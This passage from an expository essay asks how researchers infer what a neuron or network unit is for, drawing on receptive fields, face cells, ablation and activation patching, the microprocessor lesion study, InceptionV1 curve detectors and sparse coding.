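The supposed bar detector responds ten times more strongly to the edge. In general, a bar that is *h* brighter than its background produces an output of 4*h*, and an edge with a step of *e* produces at most 2*e*, so the edge produces the larger output whenever *e* is more than 2*h*. A threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to let the dim bar through also lets the bright edge through. An output of 16 could come from a bar with *h* = 4 or an edge with *e* = 8.

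There are two ways to distinguish bars from edges. The first is to make the unit nonlinear. If it divided its total by the range of brightness across its six pixels, a bar would produce 4 however bright it was, and an edge would never produce more than 2. The second is to compare the responses of several units. With identical units added two pixels to the left and two pixels to the right, the dim bar produces −8, 16, −8 across the three units, while the bright edge produces −160, 160, 0. A later unit could tell these patterns apart at any brightness, even though none of the three units signals "bar" by itself. This fits Hubel's suggestion that perceiving a line depends on a set of cells.

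So the argument refutes a claim about what a single linear cell's output means on its own, but it doesn't show that the cell has no role in finding bars.

### Curvature from shading

Object boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex prefer bars and edges, which Sejnowski and Lehky saw as a problem for the edge-detector account. These cells also respond, though less strongly, to textures and gradual changes in brightness. If only the strongest responses matter, most of these cells do nothing useful most of the time. Sejnowski and Lehky asked whether the weaker responses might carry information too, and chose the shape of surfaces as a test.

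Sejnowski and Lehky wanted to recover the curvature of a surface from an image. At any point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in another, and these directions are at right angles. The curvatures along them are called the principal curvatures. On a ball the two are equal, and on a cylinder the one along its length is zero. They describe the local shape no matter how a grid is laid over the surface. Getting them from an image is hard because shading also depends on where the light is and how the surface faces the viewer. Computer-vision researchers already had mathematical methods for recovering shape from shading, but Sejnowski and Lehky thought these relied on assumptions that no brain was likely to satisfy.

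Lehky and Sejnowski trained a network, rather than designing a circuit, to output surface curvatures from the kind of information that the visual cortex is known to receive. Its middle units came to resemble cortical edge and bar detectors, although the training did not require it to find boundaries. No one had previously connected such receptive fields with shading.

Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. A matte surface lit from the viewer's direction looks brightest where it faces the viewer and darker as it turns away. The table gives the six-weight unit's output for a cylinder lit this way and for several other scenes.

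| Six pixels | What is in front of the unit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 87, 99, 99, 87, 55 | A matte cylinder six pixels wide | 112 |
| 91, 97, 100, 100, 97, 91 | The middle of a cylinder twice as wide | 24 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | A steady ramp in brightness | 0 |
| 10, 10, 38, 38, 10, 10 | A stripe of paint on a flat board | 112 |
| 10, 10, 66, 66, 66, 66 | The edge of a bright object | 112 |

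The unit's output falls from 112 to 24 when the cylinder's curvature halves, so it would help in estimating curvature. It would not be enough on its own, because doubling the light would double the output, and a painted stripe can produce the same output as a cylinder.

A physiologist who tested this unit with slits of light would find that it responds like a typical bar cell. They would have to follow its output into its projective field to learn that it contributes to an estimate of curvature. Suppose that in one network the unit helps to measure shape because it connects positively to an output for "strongly curved" and negatively to an output for "flat", while in another network an identical unit connects to an output that counts painted stripes. The two units serve different purposes, even though they have the same receptive field and respond identically to all five rows of the table.

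Lehky and Sejnowski's network shows that receptive fields of this kind can arise in a system that computes shape from shading. A cell's preference for bars is therefore not enough to show that the cell is there to find bars. The network doesn't establish that cells in the cortex compute shape from shading, and it doesn't rule out the older account.

Tracing a unit's outputs is much easier in a network, where every outgoing weight can be inspected, than in a brain. Even so, anatomy gives some reason to think that cells that respond similarly have different jobs. Hubel reports that the upper layers of the primary visual cortex send their output mainly to other parts of the cortex, while the fifth layer sends its output to the superior colliculus and other centres outside the cortex, and the sixth sends its output back to the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Cells selective for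 orientation are found in all of these layers, so the label "orientation cell" describes what a cell responds to but not where its signals go.

### Are face cells specific to faces?

The same dispute also arises in the inferior temporal cortex, a region further along the visual pathway that is involved in recognising objects. Taubert, Wardle and Ungerleider (2020), in *What does a "face cell" want?*, credit Charlie Gross with being among the first to find cells there that respond selectively to faces, in macaques in the 1970s. Later researchers found that many such cells cluster in small regions, now called face patches.

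A "face cell" could respond to faces as a category or to visual features that faces happen to have. Harvard's *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces* illustrates the difference with an imaginary tennis neuron. A neuron for the category of tennis would respond to a tennis ball and a racket but not to a lemon, although a lemon looks more like the ball than a racket does. A neuron for round, yellow things would respond to the ball and the lemon but not to the racket. Testing only balls and cars would not distinguish the two neurons.

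Face cells do respond to some equivalents of the lemon. *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (Ponce, Livingstone and colleagues, 2022) notes that they respond partly to clocks, fruit and single eyes. Vinken and colleagues (2023) reported that face cells respond reliably to non-face objects, most of which have neither a face-like arrangement nor a recognisable face part. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, the experimenters swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between individuals in realistic pictures of macaques. They expected cells in the anterior face patches, which researchers associate with identity, to depend on the whole face, but most depended on local features and showed little sensitivity to combinations.

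Other results fit a purely feature-based account less well. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, recorded from face-patch cells that responded to the part of a picture where something hid the face. No facial features were visible there, but the surroundings indicated that a face should be present. They conclude that such cells are sensitive to what usually appears together in the animal's experience. In humans, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe the most category-like cells, identity neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus that respond to many different images of one person.

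Some people think the face patches use a general code for objects. They describe each image by a list of features **f**, taken from a late layer of an artificial network trained to classify objects, and model a cell's response as *r* = **c** · **f**. The list **c** is the cell's preferred axis, the mixture of features that makes it fire more. For example, if the only features were "round" and "spiky", roundness might raise a cell's response twice as much as spikiness lowered it. On this view, a face cell has the same axis for all images, and faces excite it because they lie far along that axis. If this is right, investigators should find the same axis whether they test the cell with faces or with objects.

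Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, ran this test. They used brain scans to locate two face patches in macaques, then recorded from the cells while the animals looked at 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. They described every image by 60 numbers derived from AlexNet, an image classifier, and calculated each cell's axis twice, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. In the 151 cells of one patch for which both calculations worked, the two axes were essentially unrelated. The object axes mostly pointed towards the region where faces lie, while the face axes pointed in many directions. A cell's face axis explained none of the variation in its responses to objects.

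Shi and colleagues then repeated the calculation in windows of 20 milliseconds. From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes agreed, as the general account predicts. After about 100 milliseconds the face axis changed. In 62 per cent of the cells in this patch it clearly reversed in the two main dimensions, and the cells became sensitive to finer details such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. Objects did not produce this switch. Even pictures of headless animal bodies, which excited the cells more than some faces did, did not trigger it, so a strong response was not enough.

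They propose that the cells first help to detect a face and then help to tell one face from another. To test the second part, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the face from the cells' activity. With only a few cells, the early activity gave better reconstructions, but with many cells the later activity did. A decoder trained on one period failed completely on the other. Shi and colleagues say that this resolves the debate. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Shahab Bakhtiari, who was not involved, similarly says that the two sides were looking at the same cells at different moments. Johannes Fahrenfort, who was also not involved, doubts that the switch has to be from detecting to discriminating, and suggests that it could reflect a change in perceptual organisation or conscious experience.

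The experiment is good evidence for specialisation, and better than a large response to faces would be, because it shows that the cells process faces differently from other things. But the specialisation is narrower than the phrase "face cell" suggests. The same cells respond to objects along a stable axis, and only about half of the responsive cells in each patch passed even a lenient test of preferring faces. Shi and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent switches outside the face patches, in cells shown their own preferred objects, so the face system may be the clearest case of switching that happens throughout the region. A decoder can recover information about identity from the late activity, but this does not show that the monkey's brain uses it.

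Objects that look like faces could help settle the matter. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* reports on 44 patients with electrodes in the visual cortex. Of 773 recording sites that distinguished faces or face-like objects from other objects, 591 were selective for human faces only and 162 for both human faces and face-like objects. In macaques, Taubert and colleagues found that some face patches respond to illusory faces, and Shi and colleagues found that illusory faces produced weaker switches than real ones. Doris Tsao, a member of their team, predicts that the switch will occur when the viewer sees the object as a face. Testing this requires animals that can report what they see, because the image alone doesn't determine whether they see a face.

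### What the choice of images hides

Hubel and Wiesel's cells seemed unresponsive until a piece of glass happened to cast a line. The opposite mistake, misnaming a unit that does respond, is easier to make and harder to notice, because researchers name a unit as soon as it responds well to something in the test set. To find the face patches, Shi and colleagues compared pictures of faces with pictures of hands, bodies, gadgets, and fruit and vegetables. This is a sensible way to find a region worth studying, but it would pick out the same region if the units there responded to any other property that the faces share and the other pictures lack. The only labels available are the categories that the experimenters put in.

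Random patterns are one way to avoid relying on human categories, since nobody chooses what they depict. An experimenter can show a cell thousands of them and work out from its responses how each point in the image affects it. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* notes that this reconstructs a cell's full receptive field on the assumption that the cell is linear, meaning that it adds up the separate effects of each point. The method can fail when that assumption is wrong. If a cell fires equally to a bright bar and to a dark bar in the same place, for example, averaging the patterns that excite it would cancel the two and leave a blank.

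More recently, Ponce and colleagues connected an algorithm called XDream to a network that generates images, including images of nothing in particular. The algorithm uses the cell's responses to each batch of images to choose the next, and over many rounds the images come to excite the cell strongly. For face cells, the final images were as effective as photographs of faces, but people judged them to be distinct from real faces. Ponce and colleagues conclude that these cells are better described as tuned to visual features than to faces as a meaningful category.

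This is an advance because the search can find a powerful stimulus that no experimenter would have thought to include. But it covers only images the generator can produce. It also finds the peak of a cell's response, whereas Sejnowski and Lehky asked about the weaker responses that a cell gives most of the time. And a face cell that responds strongly to an image of something else may still be for faces, if the monkeys and their ancestors never encountered such images.

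For a linear unit, we can predict the result of the search from the weights. If brightness can range from 0 to 100, the image that most excites the six-weight unit is 0, 0, 100, 100, 0, 0, which is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. This image is a perfect bar, and it would be the same whether the unit's output went to a circuit for outlines, stripes or curvature, because it depends only on the unit's weights.

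### Which functions responses can rule out

A unit's responses are most useful for ruling out possible functions. If a unit responds reliably to clocks, it doesn't respond only to faces, and if an edge produces the same output as a bar, that output alone doesn't signal a bar. If a unit's response doesn't vary at all with some property, no later stage can recover that property from the unit alone. For example, the six-weight unit outputs 0 for every steady ramp, however steep, so its output alone can't distinguish a steep ramp from a shallow one. These conclusions hold only for the conditions tested. Hubel and Wiesel's cats were anaesthetised, and anyone who averaged a face cell's responses over the whole presentation would have blended two different codes.

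A unit can play a part in perceiving a property even if its responses carry no information about that property. Suppose a patch of wall sends a brightness of 40 to the eye. It could be dark paint that reflects 40 per cent of a light of strength 100, or pale paint that reflects 80 per cent of a light of strength 50. If pale and dark walls are equally common under both lights, a unit that measures only the strength of the light carries no information about the paint. But a later unit can use that measurement to identify the paint correctly each time, by dividing 40 by the strength of the light, and could not do so without it. Someone who recorded only from the light-measuring unit would have no reason to connect it with the colour of walls. To discover the connection, they would have to follow the unit's output or switch the unit off.

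## Do damage and intervention show what it is for?

The system that tells pale paint from dark divides the output of its brightness unit by that of its light unit. The light's strength is either 100 or 50. The answer is the share of light the paint reflects, which is 0.8 for pale paint and 0.4 for dark. An experimenter who knew none of this could still find out which units matter by interfering with them and seeing whether the answer changes.

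### Three kinds of interference

In an ablation, the experimenter runs the system on an input, removes one part, runs it again on the same input and compares the results. In an artificial network, removing a unit means replacing its output with a fixed value, usually zero or its average.

Stimulation makes a unit more active than the input alone would make it. In a brain, this often means passing a weak current through an electrode. In an artificial network, researchers call a similar intervention steering.

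In activation patching, the experimenter runs the system on one input and saves a unit's activity. The experimenter then runs the system on a second input, replaces the unit's activity with the saved value, and lets the later units compute their activity with that replacement in place.

Here is what each would do to the system while it looks at a pale wall in dim light.

| What the experimenter does | What the system computes |
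|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 / 50 = 0.8, pale |
| Replaces the light unit's output with its average, 75 | 40 / 75 = 0.53, neither paint |
| Drives the light unit up to 100 | 40 / 100 = 0.4, dark |
| Copies in the light unit's output from a dark wall in bright light | 40 / 100 = 0.4, dark |
| Copies in the brightness unit's output from a dark wall in bright light | 40 / 50 = 0.8, pale |

The ablation is evidence that the right answer for this scene depends on the light unit, but it doesn't show what the unit contributes. The stimulation is evidence that extra activity in the unit is enough to change the answer to "dark" if everything else stays the same. An experimenter who stopped there might well call it a dark-paint unit, although the paint has no effect on it.

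Patching identifies which parts of a system cause a difference between two outputs. Here, the system gives different answers to the two scenes because of the light unit. The brightness unit is also essential, but it contributes nothing to the difference because it happens to output 40 in both scenes. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a language model completing sentences about the capitals of Italy and France. Patching can find the parts that make the answer "Rome" rather than "Paris", but not the parts that make the answer a city in both cases. A narrower version, path patching, changes only what one unit sends to one other unit, which isolates a single connection in the first unit's projective field.

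All three methods test what a unit does in the system as it stands, so at best they reveal its causal-role function.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong?

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily check whether their methods lead to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It and a nearly identical sister chip powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do its computing. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a neuroscientist would treat three behaviours of an animal.

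They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the machine still got far enough to draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than 3,510.)

A researcher who interpreted these results like those of a brain lesion study might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion grossly misleading. The transistors make up simple circuits such as adders, which sum binary digits, and any program may need to add. If damage stops only Donkey Kong, the likely reason is that this game needs some operation at start-up that the other two don't.

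Someone could make the same mistake with a typewriter by disabling one key at a time and testing the machine only on the words "table", "chair" and "quilt". Disabling E spoils only "table", so E looks like the key for "table", although it is the most common letter in English. Testing more words would expose the mistake, and Jonas and Kording likewise expect that their result would not carry over to other games.

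Recording from the chip was no more helpful. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors were not directly related to it. They think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, because they could then have seen which parts that operation needs.

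Even a correct label may explain little. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) describes an imaginary neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that can't display a picture properly all have damage to the video card. She rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how it produces a picture.

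### Brains and networks are not chips

Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that failed on the 6502 chip to do better on a brain. They accept that a small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas nobody designed the brain. They also accept that brains are noisy, do many things in parallel and can survive a good deal of damage, and that a large mammal's brain has far more specialised parts than the chip. But Jonas and Kording point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

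Trained networks differ from the 6502 in a way that matters for specialisation. The 6502 reads its games from memory outside the chip, and the same transistors would run any other game, so none of them could be specific to Donkey Kong, whatever the lesion results suggested. A trained network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its own connections, and some of these could matter for only one category of object.

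*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a search for such connections in a vision network. The researchers removed connections while checking how well the remaining ones matched the full network on a single category. Typically, 5 per cent of the connections were enough to reach 85 per cent of the full network's score. Pairs of circuits for different categories shared from less than 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent of their parts. Damage could therefore plausibly affect one category and spare another, at least when their circuits share very little.

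This means that trained networks, unlike the chip, may contain specialised parts. But if an experimenter has tried only three tasks, finding that damage to a part disrupts just one of them still doesn't show that the part is for that task.

### Ten units that respond to curves

Cammarata and colleagues studied ten curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They used several kinds of evidence, each with different weaknesses, so that a mistake in one would probably show up in another.

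The first test used natural images sampled at every level of one unit's activity. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing how active the unit had been, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The images that activated the unit most were reliably curves, which rules out the possibility that its strongest responses are mainly to something else.

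The unit's weak responses were harder to interpret. It was active in about 11 per cent of cases, usually only slightly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of those pictures. When the team weighted each level of activity by how often it occurred, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The team attributed much of the rest to labelling errors, because faint curves often appeared in images they made to show which earlier units had driven the response. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they made those images using the unit's own incoming weights, which favour curves. The images would tend to look curved even if the original picture had no curve.

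The unit responded strongly to plain drawings of curves, which rules out clocks as the explanation, and it did so across a wide range of radii, colours and brightnesses. But a unit that responded to any shape containing a line at the right tilt might respond the same way. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles, each made of two straight lines. The unit responded somewhat when either line had the right tilt, more when the two lines together came closest to a curve, and more still as the corner became rounder. However, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the unit's response by several standard deviations, so the label "curve detector" predicts its typical behaviour better than its response to any particular image.

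The team next tested tuning by angle. A tuning curve, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains, shows how a unit's response changes as one property of the input changes. When the team rotated pictures that excited one curve unit, its response faded and the next unit's grew. This makes it unlikely that the ten units detect ten unrelated things that happen to be curved. The ten units left gaps at some angles, and other units that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports finding more curve features in the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activity by combining a few features from a large learned set. The ten units were therefore only part of the mechanism. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same angle test to features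 in transformers, a newer type of vision network.

All this evidence comes from the unit's responses to test images, and no set of test images is complete. The incoming weights help because they show how the unit produces its responses. Olah and colleagues examined the five-by-five grid of weights between a small curve unit in an earlier layer and a larger one with the same orientation in a later layer. The positive weights trace out a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. So the later unit adds up evidence for a short arc running in the right direction at each point along its preferred curve. Early curve units with the opposite orientation connect to it through negative weights, which reduce its activity. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second major cause of activity, though they say they don't understand the role of many small weights.

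Later units for shapes such as circles and spirals use the signal. One of these units looked like another curve detector, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs then showed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from the side. Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a tilted-circle detector, but they say this is a judgement call.

Finally, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a replacement by setting the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the original curve units work. The hand-built units responded much like the natural ones to drawn curves of many radii and orientations, although they handled colour and texture less well. By a demanding standard that Jonas and Kording mention, someone understands a part of a system when they can describe it accurately enough to replace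 it with a synthetic one. The hand-built units come close to meeting that standard for drawn curves, and they show that the proposed method is enough to produce those responses.

### What the curve study leaves open

Together, these tests are strong evidence that the units respond to curves and that the network uses their output. Olah and colleagues concede that some rare stimulus might also excite the units. It is less clear what the units are for, because training could have kept them to help detect circles, spirals, solid shapes or all of these.

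Another family of units in InceptionV1 shows that what a unit responds to can differ from what it is for. These units respond when one side of the receptive field contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out that this can happen without any object boundary, so judged by their responses, the units are not boundary detectors. But Olah and colleagues think they are useful because they help find boundaries, since an object in focus against a blurred background produces this contrast. Similarly, "curve" could accurately describe what excites the ten units without explaining why the network has them.

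The curve units also respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody has explained why. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible reasons without favouring any of them. Many curves in the modern world have such lines, including spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim. The preference might help the network to detect fur, or sharpen the contrast between a curve and its surroundings. Or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to wire up a curve detector, with no use of its own. Someone could remove only the response to the short lines and see whether the network got worse at recognising wheels or furry animals. That would help to identify a present use, but it wouldn't show why the preference arose, because a side effect can become useful later.

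### When other parts take over

Ablation can miss a part that matters. Suppose two identical filters output 40 at an edge, and a later unit passes on the larger output. Removing either filter leaves the later unit's output at 40, so an experimenter who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither filter helps find edges. Removing both would reduce the output to 0. Testing pairs catches this case, but the 6502 has more than six million pairs of transistors, and testing pairs would fail if there were a third identical filter. The 1,565 transistors that Jonas and Kording could damage without effect may therefore include some with working backups, as well as some that the three games never needed.

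Brain damage is also hard to interpret because the brain keeps changing afterwards. Jonas and Kording note that other regions can take over from a damaged one. A patient tested months after an injury may perform well because the brain has reorganised, even if the lost region used to contribute to the task.

An ordinary vision network doesn't relearn during an experiment, but its units can still compensate for one another's loss. The ten curve units respond to overlapping ranges of angles, so if one were removed, its neighbours would probably still signal many of the same curves. Damage can even improve performance. In *Dissecting sparse circuits*, removing connections at first raised the score for a category, which typically peaked at 188 per cent of the full network's score when about 13 per cent of the connections were left. The researchers suspect that the full network uses inhibition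 to settle competition between categories. If so, a connection that seems to hinder the recognition of dogs may be there to stop the network from mistaking other things for dogs.

### States the system never enters

The opposite mistake is to find an effect that the part never has in normal operation. If the experimenter had replaced the light unit's output with zero, the later unit would have had to divide 40 by zero. An engineer might prevent the error by adding 1 to the divisor, and the system would then calculate that the wall reflects 40 times as much light as falls on it. Its later behaviour would show how it handles an impossible value, but very little about the light unit's job. Sharkey and colleagues warn that perturbing a network can take it outside the conditions it was trained on and produce unusual behaviour.

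Replacing a unit's value with its average disrupts the system less than replacing it with zero, and patching disrupts it even less, because the new value comes from a real run. But values that are normal on their own can still form an abnormal combination. For example, a dark wall in dim light has a brightness of 20. If the experimenter copies in a light reading of 100 from another scene, the system divides 20 by 100 and gets 0.2, which is darker than any paint it has encountered.

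The microprocessor study also has a version of this problem. A transistor that is stuck on, unlike a missing one, may join two wires that the chip normally keeps apart. Some of the damage that stopped all three games may have done so by creating a fault rather than by removing something the games needed.

Patching several units together can also create a connection that the system doesn't use. Suppose unit A outputs 1 at an edge and 0 elsewhere, but no later unit receives its output. Unit D always outputs 0 and feeds into a later unit. An experimenter patches the sum of A and D, splitting any change equally between them. The sum is 1 when there is an edge, so copying it into a run without an edge sets A and D to 0.5 each. The later unit responds to the change in D, so the sum appears to carry the edge signal to that unit. In normal operation, D stays at 0, so the signal never reaches the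 later unit.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over this kind of case. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate such dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allows people to predict and control the network. That is a fair answer if the goal is control, but it doesn't help explain what D is for, because D does nothing until the experimenter intervenes.

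### Several accounts, one test

Even if an experimenter avoids both mistakes and finds an account that passes every test, a different account might pass them too. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough for a computer to try every possibility. Their main example is a network trained on XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the inputs are two pixels, each either dark (0) or light (1), XOR is a crude edge detector, because it gives 1 when the pixels differ.

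One circuit can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose unit P outputs twice the left pixel plus the right pixel, and unit Q outputs the left pixel plus twice the right pixel. A later stage switches on when the outputs of P and Q add up to exactly 3.

| Left pixel, right pixel | P | Q | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, dark | 0 | 0 | Off |
| Dark, light | 1 | 2 | On |
| Light, dark | 2 | 1 | On |
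| Light, light | 3 | 3 | Off |

Two readings fit every row. In the first, we count each unit as "on" when it outputs 2 or more, so P detects light on the left, Q detects light on the right, and the later stage responds when exactly one of them is on. In the second, we count P as on from 1 upwards and Q as on only at 3, so P detects that at least one pixel is light, Q detects that both are, and the later stage responds when P is on and Q is off.

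Patching is a stricter test. If we copy P's output of 2 from the "light, dark" row into the "dark, dark" row, the total is 2 and the later stage stays off, although the left-and-right reading predicts that it should come on. If we copy the same 2 into the "dark, light" row, the total is 4 and the stage switches off, which contradicts the other reading. Patching rules out both readings in this circuit, though one might hope that in a real network it would rule out all but one.

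Méloux and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. Their XOR network had two layers of three units between its inputs and output. They found 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed. For each part, they found an average of about 536 ways of reading its units as logical steps that fitted its activity, as in the example above.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each might be carried out. They tested matches with a form of patching, in which they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked whether the two still gave the same output. 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

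Some of this variety may be real. If a network contains two complete routes to the same answer, an account of either route is correct but incomplete, because the network has a backup. But backups can't explain hundreds of readings of a single circuit. Choosing the simplest account isn't enough either, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not narrow the accounts to one.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true breakdown into parts. Biologists can describe a nerve cell as firing or as opening and closing its ion channels, and neither description is the only real one. This is a good reason to accept several descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't explain away the XOR result. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts with the same aim and the same kind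 of simplification. "P detects light on the left" and "P detects light anywhere" are rival claims about the same unit at the same level.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but they also tested a larger one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Among the small networks, the typical number of acceptable circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as each hidden layer grew from two units to five.

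By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks of the same size to compute several logical functions at once, the number of acceptable accounts fell as they added functions, up to about four. They had expected this, reasoning that a network with more tasks has to use its units more efficiently and may have fewer to spare for each one.

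## Does knowing the goal of learning settle the function?

Adding tasks narrowed the possible accounts of those small networks, which suggests that it helps to know what a mechanism has to achieve. An investigator can start with a problem, derive or train a good solution to it, and see whether the mechanism resembles that solution. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, a review of research on how animals see movement, argues for this approach. If a property of a real visual system appears in a model when it is optimised for a task, that is a compelling reason to think the property helps with the task.

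### What, why and how

Marr gave the classic statement of this strategy in *The Philosophy and the Approach*. He imagines that someone finds a "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. We would then know that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how to build one out of simpler cells. Marr argues that we have to understand any information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrates with a cash register.

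The level of computational theory covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't matter, two piles should cost the same whether the customer pays for them together or separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions provably define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the device adds, for example by using Arabic numerals, starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The level of implementation covers what physically carries out the algorithm, and the same algorithm can be carried out by a cash register's wires and transistors or by a child with a pencil.

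The levels are only loosely connected, so someone can be right about one and wrong about another. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for combining the images from the two eyes because experiments on human observers counted against it, but their theory of what the brain computes from those images stayed the same.

Marr thought computational theory mattered most. He wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because it takes aerodynamics to make sense of a feather's shape. He also describes how Poggio and Werner Reichardt worked out the equations by which a housefly steers towards small moving things. The steering would intercept another fly a few inches away but not an elephant 100 yards away, and flies do waste energy chasing falling leaves. The goal of catching up with nearby flies explains both the system's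 settings and its mistakes.

The cash register is an easy case because everyone knows the rules of shopping, and they allow only one operation. In vision, the investigator has to guess the rules, and different guesses may lead to the same mechanism.

### A goal that never mentions edges

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied the strategy to the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found in the visual cortex. They proposed that these cells describe natural images in a way that keeps most of the cells quiet most of the time, which is known as sparse coding. Their model rebuilds each small patch of an image by adding up learned patterns in different amounts:

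*I*(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*).

Here *I*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the patch at each pixel, *φ*ᵢ is one of the patterns, and *a*ᵢ is how much of that pattern the patch needs. Each *a*ᵢ stands for the activity of one unit. Training looks for the patterns that give the lowest cost, on average, over many patches:

*E* = Σ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σ *a*ᵢ *φ*ᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + *λ* Σ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the rebuilt version, summed over the pixels. On its own, it would not favour any particular patterns, because any sufficiently varied set can rebuild every patch exactly. The second term penalises activity. Olshausen and Field tried several versions of *S*, including the absolute value of the activity and log(1 + *x*²), with similar results. All of them penalise one strongly active unit less than several weaker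 ones with the same total power (the sum of their squares). The constant *λ* sets how much accuracy is traded for less activity, and *σ* just sets the scale.

A row of four pixels can show the penalty's effect. Let *S* be the absolute value and *σ* be 1, with brightness measured relative to the average so that it can be negative. In one set of patterns, each pattern is a single pixel. The other set has four stepped patterns: ½, ½, ½, ½; −½, −½, ½, ½; ½, −½, −½, ½; and ½, −½, ½, −½. Either set can rebuild any row perfectly, so only the penalty differs.

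| Row | Activities with single-pixel patterns | Penalty | Activities with stepped patterns | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edge: −20, −20, 20, 20 | −20, −20, 20, 20 | 80 | 0, 40, 0, 0 | 40 |
| A dot: 0, 0, 40, 0 | 0, 0, 40, 0 | 40 | 20, 20, −20, 20 | 80 |

Which set is better therefore depends on the rows the system usually receives. The penalty also removes weak activity. If *λ* is 10, a unit in either set whose exact activity would be 40 settles at 35, and one whose exact activity would be 4 drops to 0, because the gain in accuracy would be smaller than the added penalty.

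Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of nature in the American northwest. The patterns started out random. For each patch, the program found the activities that minimized the objective function, and after every 100 patches it adjusted the patterns slightly by gradient descent. After about 400,000 patches the patterns stopped changing. Most had become small, tilted stripes, each confined to part of the patch and tuned to a particular scale. When Olshausen and Field mapped the units with single spots, as a physiologist would, the receptive fields closely resembled the patterns. The receptive fields had a frequency range of about 1.1 octaves and a length-to-width ratio of about 1.3, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of about 2 for real simple cells.

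The learning objective has no term for edges or tilt, so the tilt had to come from the photographs. Tests on artificial images support this. The same program learned single pixels from images that Olshausen and Field made by switching on a few pixels at random, and it learned stripes from images they made out of a few striped patterns.

The goal also affects which patterns are learned. Principal components analysis, an older method, finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation as possible and whose amounts are uncorrelated. On natural images, it produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, most of them unlike any known cortical receptive field. Noise with the same mix of spatial frequencies as the photographs, but with positions scrambled so that it had no edges, gave patterns that looked the same.

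Olshausen and Field conclude that preserving information and keeping activity sparse are together enough to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. Their experiment supports this, although it doesn't cover other properties, such as some cells' preference for one direction of movement. But a goal that could produce a mechanism may not be the one that did, and Olshausen and Field expected that several related algorithms could arrive at similar results.

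### Other goals, similar filters

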